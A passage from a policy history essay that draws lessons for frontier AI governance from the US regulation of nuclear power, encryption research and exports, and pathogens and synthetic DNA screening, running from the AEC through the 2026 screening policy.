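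Even so, the laboratories have long outlasted the AEC. They still maintain the nuclear stockpile, and because of their knowledge of weapons, Anthropic could turn to the government for help testing its models for nuclear risks.

### Private reactors under licence

The 1946 law did not allow a commercial nuclear industry. By the early 1950s power companies wanted to experiment with reactors, and in 1953 they told Congress that they could make progress only with better access to technical data. Officials wanted change for a different reason, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* by J. Samuel Walker (2000), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian. The country did not urgently need nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. One AEC commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race" and said that other countries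 would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel. Congress provided for construction permits, public hearings and the power to revoke a licence. A company first submitted a safety analysis to get a construction permit, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) checked the finished plant before allowing the company to load fuel. The technology was too new for uniform standards, so AEC staff judged each design separately, and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then reviewed it.

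Even under the new law, companies needed permits to see restricted data, so information spread more slowly than one might expect. By June 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission had 1,327 of these permits in effect. In an accelerated review that year, it released 9,100 of about 18,700 classified documents to the public. A government that keeps this much information secret needs permanent staff to decide what can be released.

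The AEC took its radiation limits from an outside committee of American radiation specialists. The committee had no legal authority, but the AEC wrote its recommended maximum doses into binding regulations that took effect in 1957. Members of the public could receive at most a tenth of the dose allowed for workers. When the committee lowered its recommendations during the public argument over fallout from bomb tests, the AEC adopted the lower limits within a few years. Radiation limits are a precedent for the public limit on AI risk that Khlaaf and Myers West want, because the AEC set them before the science was settled and tightened them later.

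Companies also wanted protection against the cost of a disaster. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get but too little for a serious accident near a city. A General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a reactor in Illinois without government help. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover. Walker says Senator Clinton Anderson chose that figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the possible damage. The law ensured that victims would receive some money, but it also moved much of the financial risk from the companies to taxpayers. If a government insured frontier AI developers in this way, they would have less reason to be careful unless it also inspected them.

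### Promoting and regulating in one agency

After 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Officials knew that an accident could destroy the young industry, so they had a commercial reason to care about safety as well as a legal one. But they also worried that strict rules would frighten investors away. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was unnecessary regulation, which might kill the technology at birth.

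The two aims conflicted in a dispute over a reactor near Detroit. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more fissile material than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee on safeguards concluded that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June, before the AEC had decided whether to grant the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that the companies had already spent $8 million and that he planned to attend the groundbreaking in August.

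Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, then revealed the advisers' doubts to Congress. The AEC refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan and offered the Joint Committee a copy only on condition of confidentiality. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to approve a conditional permit, which required the companies to answer the safety questions before they could operate the plant. One member of the majority admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

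The plant, Fermi 1, opened in the 1960s. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted. The accident showed that the advisers had been right to ask for more evidence about the design. But nobody was hurt, so defenders of the 1956 decision could also say that the plant's safeguards had worked.

In Walker's account, the AEC's early regulations reflected the best scientific advice available, and its officials never promised that accidents were impossible. But they found it easier to assume that scientists would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors without encouragement. Because this mistake comes from an agency's goals, an agency with good experts and ample legal authority can still make it, and more staff would not have corrected it at the AEC.

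After the Detroit dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered moving regulation into a separate agency. They advised against it, mainly because they thought a body that only regulated would struggle to recruit good people. Senator Anderson instead pushed through smaller reforms as part of the 1957 insurance law. The law made the safeguards committee permanent, opened its reports on licence applications to the public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

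Critics of the AEC's safety standards multiplied during the 1960s, and eventually even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate its regulation from its promotion. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons. Congress had first examined the idea in 1956. Recruitment was easier in 1974 than it would have been then, because Congress could move a large regulatory staff out of the AEC.

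A new AI agency would face a similar choice between expertise and independence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology exports. Its testers therefore have contact with the industry but work under officials who want American companies to sell more. The reforms of 1957 suggest that a government can partly remedy this without creating a new agency, by publishing its technical advisers' findings before acting on them.

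### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

The American government built the bomb itself, whereas private companies built frontier AI. Even so, DuPont's engineers probably knew more about running Hanford than any Army officer did. The government's advantage was that it paid for the work from the start, owned the plants and was the only lawful customer for a bomb. When Congress created a government monopoly in 1946, it displaced almost no existing business. A similar law for AI would take property from companies with investors and millions of customers, and the compensation alone would cost far more than the Manhattan Project did.

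Physics also made the nuclear monopoly easier to enforce. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and Congress could allow research with small amounts because a researcher with too little material could not make a bomb. AI has no equally stable threshold. The computing needed for a given ability falls as methods improve, which is why the cost limit in California's SB 1047 looked outdated so soon. Unlike plutonium, model weights can also be copied, and someone who steals them can make as many copies as they have room to store.

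Supporters of stronger controls reply that frontier AI depends on scarce materials too. Training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centres that house them are large enough to see from space and need as much electricity as a town. A government could require companies to report large chip purchases and training runs while exempting small users, much as the AEC tracked uranium without burdening prospectors. This is a good answer for training, because officials would learn who can build a frontier model, probably months before the model exists.

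The answer is weaker after training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and hospitals, film studios and weather forecasters use the same chips, so a government could not treat everyone who owns them as a potential weapons-maker. The United States also does not control the whole supply chain. In 1946 it owned the only plants that had made material for a bomb, but the most advanced chips today come mainly from Taiwan. Controls on hardware can therefore slow the spread of new frontier models, but they do little to contain a model that has already leaked.

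The closest nuclear precedent for a leaked AI model is the rule on restricted data, which worked badly once the information was outside government hands. In 1979 the Justice Department sued under the rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

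## Encryption and the US government, 1975 to 2000

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, had no law like the one on restricted data. The US government relied instead on a near-monopoly on expertise. President Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) by a secret memorandum in 1952 to intercept foreign communications and protect the government's own. For the next two decades, most Americans who did advanced work on codes worked for the agency or its contractors. The NSA therefore rarely needed legal power over anyone else, and it had little when outsiders began making discoveries.

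### Academic research ends the monopoly

Until the mid-1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way to agree on a key over a line that others might be monitoring. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Online shops later depended on these methods to take payments from strangers.

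The NSA was already involved in civilian encryption. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified government data. The NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the encryption easier to break by trying every possible key, and critics suspected the agency of sabotaging the standard. In its summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design and asked Congress to clarify the government's role in public cryptography. Congress took almost a decade to do so. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, demonstrated the weakness of the short key with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build and found a DES key in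 56 hours.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote from his home address to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its coming symposium might break the arms export law. The institute held the symposium anyway, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. The government took no action, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), and Senate investigators found that Meyer had acted on his own.

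### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The NSA had more power over inventors who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if a defence agency asks. In 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, received a letter containing such an order for an encryption device. Disclosure could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The letter did not give a reason or an end date, or say how to appeal.

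A second order covered a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio that four inventors planned to sell for about $100. Time magazine reported that the NSA had offered them research contracts and then consulting work, and that they had refused both. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order in October.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it even though the material was already in print, and nobody senior had checked their decision. Inman set up a higher-level review. Its members disagreed about the scrambler, but he requested a secrecy order for it anyway, to "err on the side of national security". *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that no court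 had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board requested.

The Act was severe, but it applied only to inventors who brought their work to the government, not to those who published it. Inman said that if Davida had published in an academic journal, there would have been no question of a secrecy order. In 1978, Inman told the journal *Science* that he had no power over private research beyond the patent and export laws. He indicated that he would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, but Congress never gave it to him.

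### Voluntary review of research papers

Without that authority, the NSA tried to influence research through funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic science, had agreed in 1977 to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his project because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency might later classify his results. The NSF gave him the grant that December, on the condition that he give it up to 60 days to review any potentially classifiable results before publication.

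The American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included academics and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a trial of voluntary review instead.

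Under this scheme, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency promptly returned each paper with any changes it wanted and explained its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals were free to ignore the result. Davida, the only dissenter in the group, feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

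By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, and only two had raised security concerns. The authors and the agency settled both cases. Wallerstein thought three unusual conditions had helped: cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year; the reviewing agency was technically excellent; and dangerous papers were rare. The NSA still worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage.

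The first condition soon disappeared as universities and companies hired more cryptographers, many of them outside the United States. Within a few years *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, called the scheme a failure. In 1989 the NSA could not prevent the release of a paper on new codes by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox. The company submitted the paper and withheld it when the agency objected, but an outside reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Merkle presented the work at a conference the next year.

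### The Computer Security Act of 1987

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that put the NSA in charge of protecting sensitive but unclassified information in government computers. Many in Congress did not want an intelligence agency setting rules for civilian data. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the National Bureau of Standards the job of writing security standards for unclassified federal systems, drawing on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. The bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988 and now houses CAISI.

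Congress gave NIST the authority but left most of the experts at the NSA. According to Susan Landau, a computer scientist who has written histories of these disputes, NIST's computer security group had about 16 employees and a budget of $1.1 million in 1987. The NSA's unclassified computer security programme alone had about 300 employees and a budget of $40 million.

NIST therefore depended on the NSA, which Congress had meant to keep at a distance. In 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement that let a joint working group, with three members from each, review proposed standards before the public saw them. NSA staff designed the method in the digital signature standard that NIST proposed in 1991. Congress's auditors reported in 1993 that NIST followed the NSA's lead on certain cryptographic standards. If a government makes a small civilian agency responsible for a technology but leaves the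 expertise elsewhere, the agency can end up depending on whoever has that expertise.

### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a programme centred on the Clipper chip, which used a strong code designed by the NSA. A report for USACM (1994), the policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes it as a voluntary programme to protect telephone calls while meeting the needs of police. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury Department. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and listen to the calls.

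NIST made the Clipper chip design a federal standard in February 1994, although almost all the public comments were hostile. The encryption algorithm was secret, so outside experts could not test it freely. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held, and criminals could use other encryption. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the data that identified the chip to investigators, so that a wiretap could not decrypt the call. Few people outside government bought the telephones, and the programme faded within a few years.

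### Export controls on software

Because the law classed strong encryption as a munition, a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on the decision. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 40-bit encryption was far weaker than the 128-bit encryption that American customers could buy. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break the 40-bit version of Netscape's web encryption in eight days.

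Software was also much easier to export than weapons. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years and then closed the case without charges. In December 1996 the Commerce Department took over export controls on civilian encryption and wrote rules that exempted printed code. The following year volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a later version of PGP and turned it back into working software.

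### The argument that code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had invented. Officials replied that he needed a licence to export the program, his academic paper about it and his instructions in English. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write, was speech under the First Amendment. By August 1997 she had found both the State and Commerce Department rules unconstitutional, but she suspended her order while the government appealed.

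In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district judge's decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that it does not lose First Amendment protection because it is also useful. The majority also objected to the licensing system, because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, no deadline applied once a case reached the president, and the applicant could not go to court. The dissenting judge thought code was more like a tool, since most people who want encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it.

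The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in September, less than five months later, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The ruling is therefore not binding precedent. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. At a hearing in 2002, government lawyers said they would not enforce several parts of the new rules, according to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Patel ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. By then he could publish his work, but he had won no lasting judgment on the rules.

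Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a narrower but more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, which the rules counted as an export. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges said that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. They sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules. Their decision remains a precedent in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, though it did not settle whether the export controls were constitutional.

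Treating code as speech limits how a government may control it but does not rule out all control. In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed that code is speech and still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Someone who claimed a right to publish AI model weights would have a harder case than Bernstein, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. The judges in Bernstein's case relied on people's ability to read source code, and they expressly left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.

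### The end of most controls

The Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would relax the export rules, and the changes took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to most non-government customers abroad after a single technical review. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Controls remained for some buyers and for countries under embargo.

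The *Bernstein* litigation put pressure on the government, and so did software companies and their many supporters in Congress. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, so American companies could argue that the export rules were costing them sales without keeping encryption from anyone.

### Weak law or the wrong aim

Someone who thinks the law was too weak can point out that the NSA understood the technology better than anyone and saw the danger early, but had no general power to stop publication. Its review scheme was voluntary, and its export controls exempted books. The controls still had some effect, since strong encryption did not become standard in software sold abroad until about 2000. The intelligence the NSA gathered in those years may have been very valuable, but the evidence is secret.

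A stronger American law could have sent American authors to jail, but it would not have applied to a programmer in Switzerland. Research abroad had also shown that secrecy could not prevent rediscovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly discovered the main ideas of public-key encryption a few years before Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group found them independently.

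There is better evidence that control was the wrong aim. Wallerstein noted in 1982 that foreign agents might manipulate financial data, and that too much secrecy about encryption could harm national security. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the costs, after most of its committee had received classified briefings. Inman also changed his mind. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean 2015), a post for the security company F-Secure, quotes him as saying that he should have asked how soon the new systems could be put to use.

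The export controls also did damage after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites, including the NSA's own, into using the weak encryption that American companies had once built for export. Police lost access to some evidence as strong encryption spread, and they still complain about it. But encryption mainly protects its users, so openness was a better policy for it than it would be for a technology that mainly helps attackers.

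NIST took an open approach when it replaced DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to submit designs and try to break one another's, which gave a small agency help from experts it could not have hired. In October 2000 it chose a cipher designed by two Belgians, and in 2003 the NSA approved that cipher for top-secret information.

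## Genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens, 1975 to 2026

In the same decade that the NSA tried to slow down academic cryptographers, American biologists postponed some of their own experiments. They did so in 1974, before any government asked them to, and advocates of self-governance have cited them ever since. The rules that followed applied only to scientists who took federal money. Congress did not control access to dangerous pathogens until 1996, after a white supremacist had bought plague bacteria by mail, and it closed the largest gap in that law only after the anthrax letters of 2001.

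### What scientists agreed at Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually put the new gene into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria the genes for new toxins, and researchers appear to have complied.

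The scientists then met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast to decide how the work could resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* dates the meeting to February 24 to 27, 1975. About 150 people came, most of them molecular biologists. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. These precautions were both physical, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to sealed rooms, and biological, such as using strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a test tube. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the participants also voted to keep the ban on the most dangerous experiments and to press the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that was the main funder of American medical research, to set required safety levels.

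The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy, who held hearings two months later, objected that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private", as quoted in *Germ Line Gene Editing*.

### Guidelines tied to federal money

The NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976, 16 months after Asilomar. They sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment and prohibited a few kinds. Each university had to set up a biosafety committee, and a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised on difficult cases. The NIH could therefore consult some of the best experts in the field without hiring them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH director Donald Fredrickson believed the country needed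 no new regulatory machinery beyond this panel. He opened the panel's meetings to the public, which partly answered Kennedy's complaint.

The guidelines covered only some laboratories because the NIH had no legal power over research it didn't fund. It could attach conditions to a grant and withdraw the money if a scientist broke them, but this had no effect on companies without grants. In June 1978 The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that private industry could still do this research with no required safeguards.

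Many companies followed the guidelines anyway and sent their projects to the NIH for approval. The public was frightened, Congress was considering a law, and a company that ignored accepted precautions would have fared badly in court after an accident. It is hard to say how many would have complied without these pressures.

Enforcement was also lenient for scientists who took federal money. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach months later from a magazine.

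### Why Congress did not pass a law

Local governments acted first. Harvard and MIT agreed to pause riskier experiments while a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied them. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, as Time reported. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed after biologists lobbied him. Many scientists began to prefer one federal law to dozens of local ones.

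Kennedy's bill went much further than the guidelines. It would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. For a time, biology seemed likely to get a regulator like the Atomic Energy Commission.

Hardly anyone in Congress disputed the safety standards, since most of the bills would have extended the NIH guidelines to everyone. Legislators argued about who should administer the guidelines and whether federal law should override stricter local rules. The bill died in a House committee, partly because the chairmen of the committee and of the subcommittee shaping the bill disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

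At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Other researchers reported that bacteria could take up and join foreign DNA without human help. Kennedy put off action on his bill that September. The NIH substantially revised its guidelines in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months for several years, mostly to relax them.

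### Whether Asilomar supports self-governance

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that scientists and historians still disagree about the conference's wider meaning. Admirers can point out that the people closest to the technology saw the danger first, stopped voluntarily and helped produce workable rules while Congress was still holding hearings. No one has traced an outbreak to a recombinant DNA experiment from those years, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. If Kennedy had won, the country would have had a licensing commission to control a risk that experts soon judged to be small.

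Asilomar combined self-governance with government pressure. The NIH enforced the rules through its grants, Congress was threatening to legislate, and Cambridge had a binding ordinance that also covered private companies. Despite the ordinance, the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Restraint was also fairly easy for the scientists, because the moratorium lasted less than a year, involved few laboratories and came before anyone had made much money from the technique.

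The second answer is a better guide to industries with large profits at stake. The first still shows that experts can set sensible precautions before a law exists, and that a government can revise guidelines faster than statutes. But Asilomar dealt only with accidents by careful people, and a terrorist would not have submitted plans to a biosafety committee.

### Plague by mail and the anthrax letters

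In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio and a member of a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier grew suspicious when he phoned to ask why the delivery was late, but it had already shipped the vials. No law prohibited him from owning plague bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

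The next year Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, mainly in response to the Oklahoma City bombing. One section required the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and control their transfer. From April 1997 any laboratory that sent or received a listed pathogen had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to register.

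In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, and the authorities spent more than $200 million decontaminating postal buildings, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Because of the gap in the 1996 law, federal investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax.

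Congress now moved quickly, and in October the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime to possess such agents without a peaceful purpose. In June 2002, less than nine months after the first letters, President George W. Bush signed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which required laboratories to register if they merely possessed a listed pathogen.

Officials had known for years how the 1996 rule worked, but Congress changed it only after an attack. The new law might not have prevented that attack. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted government scientist who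 would have passed a criminal records check. In 2012 the government added continuing assessments of people who work with the most dangerous agents.

### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service (APHIS) jointly run the system that grew out of these laws. It covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. In the early 2020s, roughly 230 universities, companies and government laboratories were registered.

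An organisation that wants to work with a select agent applies to one of the two agencies, names an official responsible for compliance and submits plans for safety, security and emergencies. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law denies access to fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes, among others. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that it denied access to 18 people in 2024.

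Inspectors visit before an organisation starts work and at least every three years afterwards. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, on average 19 business days after the inspection. If inspectors find an urgent danger, the programme can immediately suspend work with one pathogen, by one scientist or in one room, according to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. An organisation has 30 days to fix less urgent problems, or can agree on a longer plan with regular progress reports. The 2002 law set fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, and a person who holds a select agent without registering can go to prison.

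The government has used these powers against a large institution. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, at work, and the university broke the law by not reporting the infection. The CDC suspended all the university's select agent research in 2007, and the university paid a $1 million penalty in 2008. But officials learned of the infection only after a small activist group had obtained the university's records.

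### What auditors found

The government gained legal authority faster than it developed the ability to use it. In an early audit, the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that APHIS had split the programme between its plant and animal divisions without putting anyone in charge of both. Officials did not believe any one person knew enough about both kinds of pathogen. APHIS had also not made sure that every laboratory with listed agents had registered, which was the main purpose of the law.

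The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the whole programme in 2017. It found that the CDC and APHIS had hired more inspectors and improved their training, but had no joint plan for the staff and skills they needed. The two agencies also had not formally assessed which laboratory activities were most dangerous, so inspectors might have been focusing on the wrong ones.

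The auditors also criticised the programme's lack of independence, because both agencies ran registered laboratories. This conflict of interest was milder than the one at the Atomic Energy Commission, but it had practical consequences. In 2014 a CDC laboratory failed to kill a sample of anthrax properly and may have exposed dozens of the agency's staff. The two agencies had arranged for APHIS to inspect the CDC's laboratories, but the auditors noted that the agencies had generally taken such steps only after outsiders complained.

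Even so, the Select Agent Program is the strictest part of American biosafety law. The Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity beyond that program, as Legis1 (2026) reported.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who can't get a pathogen from a registered laboratory might try to build it. In July 2002, a month after Bush signed the bioterrorism law, researchers at Stony Brook University reported that they had made live poliovirus from its published sequence, using pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The select agent rules cover the complete genomes of some listed viruses but leave out most of the shorter pieces that a skilled person could assemble.

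Companies that sell DNA began to fill this gap by screening orders and checking that customers were legitimate. In 2009 several large companies agreed on a common procedure. The government issued its first guidance in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Suppliers that followed it had to pay for software and for staff to examine suspicious orders, and competitors could avoid these costs by ignoring it.

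In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported a test that showed how weak screening was. With the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Some of those 36 did not screen their orders, and others did but missed the disguise.

Under a framework the Biden administration issued in April 2024, recipients of federal research funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, and in May he gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking in a letter whether a new version existed. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, published on October 2, Ram (2026) warned that suppliers would have to meet a stricter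 federal standard on October 13 without the guidance officials had promised.

The White House issued a replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against the whole institution.

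The policy is far stronger than the 2010 guidance, but it has the same legal basis the NIH used in 1976. It binds only people who take federal money, and a later president can change it. A privately funded laboratory may still buy DNA from a supplier that does no screening.

Esvelt welcomed the policy but said a determined attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, agree that screening gene-length DNA is no longer enough on its own, because of new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces. Their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, still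 calls the policy a big step.

Much now depends on NIST, the small standards agency that had to rely on the NSA for encryption expertise. It must write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both the screening software and the suppliers. The policy makes these duties subject to available funding. Wang reports that Drew Endy of Stanford said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

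Only Congress can extend the screening requirement to everyone. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The bill would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers and set up audits and test attacks on their screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers asked for mandatory screening. The AI companies were asking for rules on an industry other than their own, but the manufacturers had a commercial motive, since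 a law would also bind their competitors.

An American law would still let foreign suppliers sell to foreign customers without screening, and China has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign suppliers would adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

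The Senate bill and a similar one in the House will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Both have support from the industry and members of both parties. But no one has yet attacked the United States with a pathogen built from synthetic DNA, and Congress passed its 1996 and 2002 laws on access to pathogens only after terrorist attacks.

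## The British and American AI testing institutes

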